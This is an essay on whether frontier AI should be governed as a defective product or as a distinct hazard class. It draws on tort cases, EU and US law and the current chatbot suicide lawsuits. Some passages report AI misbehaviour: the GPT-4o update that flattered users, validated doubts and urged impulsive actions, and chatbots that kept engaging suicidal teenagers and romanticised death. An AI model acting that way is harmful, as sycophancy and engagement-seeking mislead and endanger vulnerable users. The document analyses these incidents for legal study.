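# AI safety as product quality or as a distinct hazard class

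## Two ways the law treats dangerous things

Legal systems control dangerous things in two main ways. They make sellers pay when a faulty product hurts someone, and they restrict who may make, keep or handle things that are dangerous even without defects. Lawyers, economists and policy writers disagree about which approach suits the most capable AI systems. Some hold what can be called the product frame, in which unsafe AI is faulty AI and the rules for defective goods can deal with it. Others hold the hazard frame, in which AI at this level is dangerous even when it is built well, so it needs the kind of rules that govern explosives or pathogens.

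### A kettle and a stick of dynamite

Suppose the cut-off switch in a kettle fails, the kettle boils dry and the kitchen burns. The owner can claim compensation from the manufacturer under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The owner has to prove that the kettle was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. The owner does not have to prove that anyone was careless, which makes this a form of strict liability. Even a careful manufacturer can therefore be liable, though it has some defences. For instance, it is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

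The case therefore depends on a defect, which is a flaw in a product's manufacture, design or instructions that makes it less safe than the law requires. If the kettle works perfectly and its owner spills boiling water on a foot, the owner has no claim under the directive, even if the burn is just as bad.

*Title 18* of the United States Code, the main body of federal criminal law, makes it unlawful to manufacture, import or deal in explosives without a licence, and regulates who may receive them and how they must be stored. A prosecutor need not show that a stick of dynamite was faulty or that it hurt anyone. A fake stick filled with sawdust would defraud the buyer but pose a much smaller danger to the neighbours. When Congress passed these provisions in 1970, it said their purpose was to reduce the hazard from "misuse and unsafe or insecure storage", and that it did not intend to burden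 mining, farming or other lawful uses unnecessarily.

The two examples contrast less sharply than they seem to, because most dangerous goods fall under both kinds of rule, in different proportions. Dynamite that goes off early in a miner's hand is a defective product as well as a hazard, and the European definition of a product, which covers all movable goods, includes dynamite. And kettles have to meet safety requirements before they go on sale.

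### Harm, hazard and risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, gives the definitions safety engineers usually use. Harm is injury to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, whether or not it ever causes any. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how far people are exposed to the hazard, whether a dangerous event occurs, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm. A crate of dynamite is the same hazard in a locked store on a moor as it is under a kitchen table, but the risk is much greater under the table, mostly because people are more exposed to it.

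The guide's definition does not specify how to combine probability with severity, which matters for AI. If the two are multiplied, an activity that kills one person every year and an activity with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people both have an expected toll of one death a year. Many people would still regulate them differently, and the calculation cannot settle whether they are right. ISO/IEC addresses this by defining safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and tolerable risk as the level society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. Deciding what is "safe enough" is therefore partly a political judgement, which standard-setters should revisit as technology improves.

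ISO/IEC's guide also assumes that every product contains some hazard and leaves some risk, so calling AI hazardous does little to distinguish it from ordinary products such as kettles. A more useful test is how much danger good design can remove. The guide puts inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second and instructions last, because guards fail and people ignore instructions. Designers can remove most of the danger from a kettle without making it less useful. Chemists can make dynamite less sensitive to shock, but they cannot remove its explosive power, because customers buy it for that power. Safety then depends on locks, distance and control over who can get it. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether it is more like the kettle or the dynamite.

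Transport law regulates dangerous goods for their inherent hazards. The United Nations' *Recommendations on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2019), model rules that governments adapt into their own law, assigns every dangerous cargo to one of nine classes according to its predominant hazard. Explosives are Class 1, infectious substances are Division 6.2 (part of the class for toxic and infectious substances), and radioactive material is Class 7. The numbers do not rank the danger. The UN defines an explosive substance as one "in itself capable" of a chemical reaction that produces gas hot enough, fast enough and at high enough pressure to damage its surroundings. This definition applies regardless of how well the manufacturer made the substance. American law uses the same nine classes, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Hazardous material classes and index to hazard class definitions*.

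A hazard class, then, is a category of things that attract special rules because of the kind of harm they can do. The UN scheme aims to let goods in these classes move safely rather than ban them, apart from those too dangerous to carry at all. An explosive's classification depends on its packaging as well as its chemistry. The United Nations experts warn that a fairly minor change of packaging can turn a lesser hazard into a mass explosion, in which almost the whole load explodes at once, so they require tests on the goods as packed.

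The transport list covers substances and physical articles, so no language model belongs on it. People who describe advanced AI as a distinct hazard class are borrowing the idea of such a class without using the list itself. The word "hazard" is broad enough for this use. OPSS's *Risk Lexicon* (2021), a glossary from Britain's product safety regulator, applies it to processes, infrastructure and activities as well as to products and substances.

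### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies build general-purpose models. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, an algorithm runs the model through this data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it on chosen examples, rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, and they alternate this work with tests until the model meets their specifications. They then build it into a system with an interface, often adding filters that block harmful requests and software that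 lets the model plan and act on a computer. They may use the system inside their own company (internal deployment) or offer it to outsiders. They may give outsiders access only through their own service, or publish the weights so that anyone can run or alter the model (an open-weight release). After deployment, they monitor and update the system. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

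The legally important date for a kettle is usually the day it goes on sale. For an AI model, several dates could matter. The model may affect outsiders while its developer is still using it internally, an update can change its behaviour long after release, and the developer cannot recall the weights once they are public. A rule that applies only at the point of sale would not cover some of these cases, but one that applies from the start of training would cover models that never hurt anyone.

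### Four questions for any frame

Whatever a lawmaker decides AI is like, the rules that follow have to answer four questions.

- What triggers a duty? For the kettle maker it is a defect that causes damage. For the explosives dealer it is being in the business at all. An AI rule might start from a harmful output, from a dangerous capability that turns up in testing, from the amount of computing power in a training run, or from the decision to release.
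- Who owes the duty? The European Union directive starts with the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is based abroad, the victim can also pursue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and where there is neither, the warehouse firm that dispatched the goods. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer too, a provision with obvious relevance to open-weight models. Explosives law works differently, in that duties follow the material from maker to dealer to buyer.
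- Does the state act before harm or after it? Courts award damages once someone is hurt. Licensing, a rule that forbids an activity until an authority permits it, operates from the first day.
- What counts as safe enough? European courts look to the safety that a person is entitled to expect. For explosives, the United States Code tells the Attorney General to write storage rules that take account of the class, type and quantity of material and of the industry's own standards. Those standards rest on long experience with blasting. Frontier AI has no comparable record, and the models change within months.

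### Before the harm or after it

The third question has the most developed theory. Economists call liability an *ex post* policy and safety regulation an *ex ante* one. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) uses these terms and examines whether the two are substitutes or complements. Liability prevents accidents indirectly. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to spend money on avoiding it, and the government doesn't have to tell it how. Regulation works directly. An authority decides what precautions to require and checks for them, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

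In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better. The first is who understands the risks. If companies understand them better than officials do, it makes sense to let companies choose their own precautions and make them pay for the harm they cause. The second is whether a company could pay, since it can't lose more than it owns. The third is the chance of a lawsuit. If only one victim in five sues, the company faces roughly a fifth of the cost of its carelessness. The fourth is administrative expense, since courts act only when there is a dispute, while inspectors have to check careful and careless companies alike. Shavell concluded that existing practice was broadly sensible, with liability governing ordinary accidents and direct regulation playing a large part where there are serious hazards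 to health or the environment.

The same four tests give mixed results for frontier AI. Developers surely know more about their models than any ministry does, which favours liability, although they may still know too little. A very large disaster could exceed what any company can pay, and a victim may never learn which model a criminal used. Both of those favour regulation. Even administrative cost may favour regulation, because if a leading system takes hundreds of millions of dollars to build, there cannot be many developers to inspect.

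In a formal companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) showed that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. Regulators set imperfect standards because they lack information, and liability gives too weak an incentive because some companies escape suit or cannot pay in full. The result is about accident risks in general, and it cannot give the right mix for a technology whose probabilities of harm nobody has measured.

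### Two claims that often travel together

People often move from saying that AI is like dynamite to saying that governments should license AI developers, but the two claims need different evidence. The comparison to dynamite depends on what models can do and how much danger remains after good engineering. To judge whether licensing would work, we need to ask the kind of questions Shavell asks, such as who has information about the risks, who can pay for the harm, who would sue, and how much inspectors would cost.

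Whether AI is a product or a distinct hazard is a separate question from whether it should need approval before release. Airliners are products, yet aviation authorities certify their designs before they carry passengers. Someone might also think that a frontier model resembles a dangerous pathogen but oppose licensing because no agency yet knows what to test for.

Supporters of product law think courts can treat unsafe AI much as they treat other defective goods, and that the prospect of damages will push developers towards safer design. Supporters of hazard law think damages come too late for the worst harms, and want permission and security measures in place beforehand. Others think neither body of law fits a technology that is so general and can act by itself.

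The policy writer Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, comes closest to that last position. On resemblance, he argues that autonomous agents break the usual chain from maker to tool to user, and that a product test cannot weigh a model's harms in one field against its benefits in another. On rules, he wants governments to look at the inputs to AI, meaning the companies that build it and control over data, computing power and models. Some of this is closer to hazard law than the label "neither" implies, because much of explosives licensing is control over who obtains a scarce and powerful input.

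Leicht also objects that product regulation does not reach models that a company uses only internally. This is right for rules that begin at the point of sale, but less certain for European liability law. The European Union directive counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, and it applies to products whose first use in the Union is commercial, even if they were never sold. Under that wording, someone outside the company who is injured by an unreleased model might well have a claim, but only after the injury and only by proving a defect.

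## Quality, reliability and defect

Someone injured by an unreleased model would have to prove a defect. The legal meaning of "defect" is broader than the everyday one, which is that a product doesn't work properly. American lawyers took most of the twentieth century to arrive at this broader definition. Engineers have had to make a similar correction, because many of them assumed that a machine that works properly is safe.

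### Reliable machines that do harm

Quality is how well a product meets its specification and the needs of its buyers. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies software and accidents, defines reliability in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. Safety, unlike reliability, does not depend on a specification, so a machine can do exactly what its designers specified and still kill someone.

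NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in this way. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during descent, they produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The onboard software treated the signals as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software had both worked, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash. It happened because the designers had not thought through how the two would interact.

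Leveson's more everyday example is a chemical plant that produces chemicals without interruption while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. The plant's purpose is to make chemicals, which is also what its customers mostly care about. Not poisoning the neighbours is a constraint on how it may make them.

Something can also be unreliable and safe. A fail-safe system enters a harmless state when it fails, and human operators sometimes prevent an accident by ignoring a procedure that turns out to be dangerous. Safety and reliability sometimes conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often but may do more damage when it does, because it bursts at a higher pressure.

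Reliability and safety also differ in chatbots. A chatbot that crashes whenever a user asks how to make a nerve agent is unreliable but, in that respect, safe, while one that gives correct, well-organised instructions every time is reliable but dangerous. Leveson also points out that nothing can count as a failure if nobody has specified or assumed any requirements. This makes failure hard to define for chatbots, because people buy them for whatever tasks come up.

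### From the poison bottle to the Buick

In the nineteenth century, a person injured by a product could generally sue only whoever had sold it to them. New York's courts made an exception for products that put life in imminent danger. In the founding case, a firm that had mislabelled a poison had to compensate the customer who ended up with it, although the firm had sold it only to a druggist.

Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick when the defective wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and he was thrown out. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another company. Buick argued that a manufacturer owed a duty of care to people other than its direct buyer only for poisons, explosives and deadly weapons, things whose normal function is to injure or destroy. Cardozo (1916), writing for New York's highest court in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, rejected this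 argument. He held that a manufacturer has a duty of care if its product is reasonably certain to endanger life when negligently made and it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again.

Modern product law therefore began by extending a rule about hazardous goods. Cardozo shifted the argument from what a product does when it works to what it does when it is badly made. The trial judge had told the jury in MacPherson that a car "is not an inherently dangerous vehicle", and Cardozo explained that this meant only that nobody expects danger from a well-built one. People who treat AI safety as product quality believe much the same about frontier AI, that a well-built system is not expected to be dangerous.

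MacPherson still had to show that Buick had been careless. He could, because a reasonable inspection would have found the bad wood and Buick had not made one. According to the dissenting judge, the wheel company had supplied Buick with eighty thousand wheels, and none before this one had been defective. Cardozo thought that a company selling finished cars was not excused from inspecting them because its supplier had a good reputation. He left open whether a victim could also sue the maker of a component, a question that matters again now that so many companies build applications on models they did not train.

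Carelessness in a factory is hard for an outsider to prove. Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was moving bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one burst and cut her hand deeply. She could not identify anything the bottler had done wrong, and a colleague had thrown the pieces away. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (Gibson, 1944), the California Supreme Court upheld her award by inferring negligence from the accident itself, since sound, properly filled bottles do not ordinarily explode when handled carefully. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the reasoning was roundabout. He argued that if juries could infer negligence even when a bottler had shown evidence of its precautions, the court might as well openly hold manufacturers liable for defects.

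Traynor based his argument on mass production. Buyers who had once dealt closely with manufacturers now faced secret processes and sealed packages, and trusted products because they recognised the trade mark. The manufacturer could anticipate some dangers, stop others from recurring, insure against the rest and spread the cost over all buyers. All of this applies to a frontier model at least as well as to a bottle of Coca-Cola. Traynor's limits are harder to apply, because he wanted liability to cover only safety in "normal and proper use", and nobody has settled what the normal use of a chatbot is.

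In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law many courts follow, took up the idea in section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts. The rule, reprinted in CALI's open textbook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, makes a commercial seller liable for physical harm from a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer", even if the seller took all possible care and the victim bought nothing from the seller. Most states adopted the rule.

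Some scholars find this history encouraging. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts can adapt product law to AI as they did to the car and then to mass production. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and opposes most new statutes for new technologies, arguing that the general law of fraud, contract and injury already covers them and lasts better. But the adaptation was slow. Twenty-eight years passed between the MacPherson case over a car wheel and the Escola case over a bottle, and another twenty-one before section 402A. Throughout those years, cars and bottles hurt people one or two at a time, which gave judges a steady supply of cases to learn from. Judges would not have that supply for a technology whose worst accidents are rare and very large.

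### Three kinds of defect

Section 402A did not spell out what makes a product defective. This mattered little at first because, as Sharkey recounts, most cases then involved a single flawed item, such as a bottle with a hairline crack. Later, victims began to sue over products made exactly as intended. In 1998, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* replaced section 402A with three categories of defect.

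- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, even if the maker took all possible care.
- A design defect exists when the seller could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and the product is not reasonably safe without it.
- A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

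The second category partly answers Leveson's point, because a lander that follows a bad specification perfectly can still have a design defect. The first is closer to a quality-control rule, and courts can apply it very literally. CALI cites the case of a Texas builder named Ledesma, whose new Ford pickup hit two parked cars. Its rear axle had come apart, either before the collision or because of it. A jury awarded him $215,380, but in 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether any part of the truck deviated from Ford's specifications. In Texas, an accident alone does not generally prove a defect. The victim has to identify the specific fault and rule out other causes.

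Few AI cases are likely to fit the manufacturing category. Everyone who uses a given version of a model is using the same weights, so no single copy is flawed in the way that one bottle in a batch can be cracked. A victim could argue that the whole model departs from its intended design, since developers write down how they want their models to behave and training only approximates it. But a court might well treat that as a design fault, and the victim would then need to show what a better design would have been. That could be expensive to prove, because even the developers only partly understand how the model works.

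In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan would use negligence law to relieve victims of some of this burden. If a model does something closely analogous to a crime or deliberate wrong, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, he would let the case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

### How courts judge a design

American courts have used two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than the ordinary consumer would expect. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong quotes the standard wording, which assumes that consumer has "the ordinary knowledge common to the community" about the product. The European rule is similar, as it is based on the safety a person is entitled to expect.

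The consumer expectations test works for exploding bottles, because everybody knows that bottles should not explode, but it is less useful for a new and complicated technology. Most people do not know how safe a chatbot could be made, so their expectations come from advertising or from what chatbots already do. If everyone knows that chatbots invent facts, an invented fact is within the ordinary consumer's expectations, and a developer could benefit from its industry's bad reputation.

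Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the benefits of a design against its dangers. Sharkey reports that most American courts now apply some version of this test to design claims, although fewer follow the Third Restatement in requiring the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design. She calls the test "negligence-inflected". In a negligence case, the court considers whether the company skipped a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken, usually by comparing the cost of the precaution with the harm it would have prevented. In a risk-utility case, the jury makes much the same comparison for a feature of the design.

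In principle, negligence is a judgement on the company's conduct, while a design defect is a judgement on the product, so a company could lose even if its engineers were honest and diligent. The Third Restatement leaves little room for such a case, because its definition of a design defect covers only foreseeable risks and reasonable alternatives, and both depend on what a sensible company would have known and done. *Congruity of Second and Third Torts Restatements* (2009) describes the change as a retreat, at least for people who wanted the law to compensate victims and spread their losses. It adds that even at the height of the strict liability movement, courts struggled to define a regime that differed from negligence's balancing of reasonableness.

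### A filter for a chatbot

Suppose that a chatbot causes an expected $10 million of harm a year, and that a filter on its answers would prevent $6 million of it. The filter's yearly cost includes the engineers, the computing power and the value of the harmless answers it blocks by mistake. Whether a chatbot without the filter is defective under the risk-utility test depends on that cost.

| Yearly cost of the filter | Filter plus remaining harm | Harm with no filter | Is leaving it out a defect? |
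|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $2m + $4m = $6m | $10m | Yes |
| $8 million | $8m + $4m = $12m | $10m | No |

If the filter costs $2 million, a company that leaves it out is selling a defective product and owes compensation to the people the filter would have protected, provided they can show that it would have caught their case. A sensible company therefore installs it, and victims bear the remaining $4 million of harm unless they can point to another defect. If the filter costs $8 million, it costs more than it saves, so the company can leave it out without penalty and the victims bear the whole $10 million.

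Without the filter, the chatbot is equally dangerous in both rows, and only the cost of making it safer differs. That cost matters because the law of design defects covers only the danger a company could reasonably have avoided. A technology that nobody knows how to make safe will therefore have few defects in this sense, however much harm it does. For the same reason, some dangerous goods that have no flaw fall outside product liability altogether.

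Victims in the second row can prove a defect only by finding a cheaper alternative. If a cruder filter would cost $1 million and prevent $3 million of harm, omitting it is a defect, even though omitting the better filter is not. This gives victims' lawyers a reason to search for cheap safety measures that the developer overlooked or ignored.

In a real case, nobody would know the figures. If one side's expert estimated that a $5 million filter would prevent $3 million in harm, and the other side's expert estimated $9 million, they would disagree about whether there was a defect. A jury would have no long accident record to help it choose between the estimates.

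### The case for leaving it to the market

Some people doubt that the law needs to do much here, because buyers already want safe AI. A bank will not pay for an assistant that ignores its instructions or deletes its records, and a programmer will drop a coding tool that does something they didn't ask for. On this view, research that makes a model follow instructions also makes it worth buying, so competition will push developers to fund that research, and those that skimp on control will lose customers long before anything terrible happens.

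This argument has considerable merit. Traynor himself observed in 1944 that manufacturers had tried to justify their customers' faith with increasingly high standards of inspection and a readiness to replace faulty goods. The argument works best when the danger falls on the buyer and the buyer can see it. Traynor wanted strict liability because buyers of mass-produced goods often can't see the danger.

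### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally tested the argument when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them to please them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

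User feedback was part of the cause. In post-training, OpenAI combines several reward signals to score a model's answers, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI offered the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also had good results, though none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' response over the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

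A believer in markets can fairly point to the speed of that reversal, since a lawsuit would have taken years. The reversal followed widespread reports from users (VentureBeat, 2025), and Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025).

Yet customers' preferences had also helped to cause the problem, and the evidence suggests that this was not a one-off. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which a sycophantic model could worsen people's judgement, while they trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The effect on trust and return held across scenarios and kinds of participant. The users whom flattery harms may therefore be among the satisfied customers. Someone whose delusions a chatbot is confirming is less likely to notice the flattery than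 the people who complained about it in April.

*What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation republished by The Star, traces the wider problem back to at least March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to The Decoder's summary, the Times found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases suggest that withdrawing the April update, an especially blatant version that was live for only a few days, did not solve the whole problem. They don't measure that update's effect, though, or show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI has since made ChatGPT safer, but this reduced usage, according to a passage from the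 investigation that opens *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*.

Product law might have handled the April update to GPT-4o better, assuming that courts accept a chatbot as a product. The previous version was an obvious alternative design, and OpenAI could restore it in a day. An ordinary user, even one who enjoys the compliments, probably does not expect a chatbot to endorse delusions. A victim would still have to prove that the flattery caused the injury, which is difficult when the injury is a mental breakdown.

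### People who buy nothing

ChatGPT's users could at least complain or stop using it. The market argument is much weaker for people who never chose the product, such as the neighbours of Leveson's chemical plant.

In the earlier example, a $2 million filter prevents $6 million of harm. If $1 million of that harm would have fallen on the chatbot's customers and $5 million on strangers, the customers would pay at most $1 million for the filter, and less if it sometimes refuses them things they want. No company could recover the filter's cost by charging them for it, although everyone taken together would be $4 million better off with it. Obedience makes this problem worse when the customer means harm. To someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers, an obedient and dependable model is a high-quality product, and every safeguard makes it a worse one.

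Liability can correct some of this by making the company pay for harm to strangers. After *MacPherson*, as Sharkey notes, even a pedestrian hit by a defective car could sue its manufacturer, and the Third Restatement covers harm to persons or property in general. But product law developed around the customer, and section 402A refers throughout to the "user or consumer". This special focus on consumers' interests is one of Ramakrishnan's reasons for preferring negligence law for general-purpose models. The consumer-expectations test fits strangers especially badly, since a pensioner defrauded with a chatbot's help may never have used one and had no expectations of it. Under the risk-utility test, a jury can count the pensioner's loss along with everyone else's, but the developer is liable only if it passed up a safeguard worth its cost.

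## Whether AI models are products in law

These rules about defects apply only if a court accepts that the thing that caused the harm is a product. A kettle clearly is, but American courts doubted for decades whether software was, and they now have to decide whether chatbots are.

Whether an AI model counts as a product can change who has to prove what. Under California's standard jury instruction on design defects, which Ramakrishnan quotes, victims have to show that the company supplied the product, that they were harmed, and that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. The company then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a negligence case, by contrast, victims normally have to prove that the company was careless.

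### Mushrooms and flight charts

Software long fell outside product liability because it has no physical form and because companies often supply it as a service. Sharkey explains that courts exempted services from strict liability to protect professionals such as doctors, accountants and architects, who sell their judgement and should be liable only if they use it carelessly. One California court defined a product as a physical article made by a manufacturing process, and a service as "no more than direct human action or human performance". A chatbot fits neither definition, because nothing physical reaches the customer and no human performs the work.

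Courts were also reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, people had become severely ill after eating wild mushrooms they found using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. A federal appeals court threw out their product claims against the publisher. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. The judges in *Winter* saw a chart as a tool, but they likened the encyclopedia to a book on how to use a chart, which they considered "pure thought and expression". Later courts followed *Winter* in rejecting product claims over travel guides, nursing textbooks, magazine articles and diet books.

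Someone has since been hospitalized because an AI system misidentified a poisonous mushroom. The victim's lawyer could compare the system's answer to a chart because the user relied on it directly, while the developer's lawyer could compare it to the encyclopedia because it consisted of words. Sharkey doubts that such a case should depend on the form the information took.

### Apps and social media

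Some courts, however, have treated apps as products. In *Brookes v. Lyft*, a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver argued that the company's app was unreasonably dangerous because drivers had to look away from the road to answer its messages. According to Sharkey, the Florida court treated the app as a product largely because Lyft was in the best position to control the risk. In *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), the Missouri Court of Appeals also held that Lyft's app is a product. Ramakrishnan counts this among several prominent recent rulings that favour treating software as a product, though he considers the law unsettled.

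Courts disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, considered whether each of the platforms' features was more like tangible property or more like ideas and expression. She let product claims proceed over features such as endless feeds and the lack of limits on screen time. The same year, a California state judge held that social media platforms are not products. The judge reasoned that product law presumes a product is "a static thing", while users of the same algorithm do not all have the same experience. The judge still let the victims' negligence claims proceed.

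The state judge's reasoning would apply even more strongly to a chatbot, which composes a new answer for every user. Under the federal approach, a victim could focus the claim on features that are the same for everyone, such as a missing age check or the lack of any alert when a user talks about suicide.

### The chatbot cases

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that he had become obsessed with a chatbot on the company's Character.AI app. The company argued that its chatbot was software rather than a tangible good. Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument in May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, explains that the ruling treats the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about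 the ideas or expressions in it.

Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google argued that the chatbot's words were constitutionally protected speech. Conway replied that they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM (large language model) are speech" (Brittain, 2025). She kept Google in the case over claims that it had helped Character Technologies. The company's two co-founders also remained defendants, which Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project considered especially notable.

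The ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is important but preliminary. Conway was deciding whether to dismiss the case before trial, and at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. In July 2025 she refused to clear the way for an early appeal, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had decided whether the app was defective or an appeals court had reviewed Conway's reasoning.

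*Raine v. OpenAI* is still open. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI had technology to block dangerous conversations and used it to stop people obtaining copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If true, this would help them greatly under the risk-utility test, because OpenAI would already have built the safer design. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI has responded that Adam already had a mental illness, which is an argument about what caused his death.

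In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service is central to the cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI says it is a service.

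Earlier trial rulings do not bind Schulman either. In a tentative California ruling on Uber's app, *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), Judge Marcella McLaughlin noted that written trial court rulings have no value as precedent. She also thought that, at the start of a case, the victims needed only to allege that the app was a product and could try to prove it later.

One of the newer San Francisco cases shows how hard it may be to separate a chatbot's design from its ideas. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT had acted as a philosophy mentor, produced dark philosophical statements to keep him engaged and romanticised the deaths of ancient Stoics. A book containing the same sentences would almost certainly count as expression under *Winter*. The families' lawyers, however, say they are suing over design decisions that put emotional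 intimacy ahead of safety. They can point to things no book could have done, such as continuing a conversation with a boy who had asked whether he should kill himself.

Eight state attorneys general largely avoided the product question when they sued OpenAI in October 2026. Their main allegation was that the company had made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A false promise can mislead customers whether the company sells a product or a service, so these cases may succeed even if Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service. But they depend on what OpenAI told the public, and a company that promised less would be less exposed to such suits.

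### Scale as a reason to call AI a product

Sharkey wants courts to stop asking whether software resembles a physical object. Under the Third Restatement, judges should look at the purposes of strict liability when the definition of a product gives no clear answer. Some courts already do this. A federal court in Hawaii held that scuba lessons were not products, partly because the company sold them to a small group of tourists rather than to the general public. An Ohio court reached the same result for a one-off swimming pool, whose builder could not spread the cost of an accident over thousands of buyers. Another court held that navigation charts were products because they were "simply mass-produced".

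By this reasoning, ChatGPT is a product, since everyone starts from the same mass-marketed code. An AI agent trained on a single law firm's files to imitate its work might be closer to a service. Sharkey goes further, arguing that the massive scale on which AI can do harm is itself a reason to classify it as a product. She sees this as the same step that Cardozo took for cars and Traynor for mass-produced goods.

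Her argument is convincing where the scale comes from copying. One bad update can reach hundreds of millions of people within days, and product law developed for manufacturers whose single mistake reaches many strangers. It is less convincing where the scale comes from the size of a single disaster. A bursting dam can drown a town, but that does not make it a product, and the people downstream need some legal protection whatever judges call the dam. A model can also have the second kind of scale without the first. A biology model built for one laboratory is not mass-marketed, so it looks like a service, yet it might be more dangerous than anything on public sale.

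Sharkey also has practical reasons for wanting product law to apply. The threat of lawsuits makes companies keep testing after release, as drug companies do, and brings out information that regulators can later use to write standards. She would combine product liability with government review before release, like that for drugs and medical devices, and sees liability as a stopgap until such a system exists.

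Product law would also cover companies further up the supply chain. Cardozo left open whether victims could sue the maker of a component, and California's Supreme Court has since held that they can. Sharkey concludes that the developer of a general-purpose model may be liable for a defect in it even if another company built the application. A manufacturer may sometimes also be liable for harm from parts that others add. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, a company sold bare metal turbines, and others fitted the additional parts they needed, which contained asbestos. The US Supreme Court held that the turbine maker could be liable for failing to warn the workers. Sharkey suggests that the developer of an image generator might similarly have to act once it learns that people are retraining its model on child abuse images.

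### The European answer

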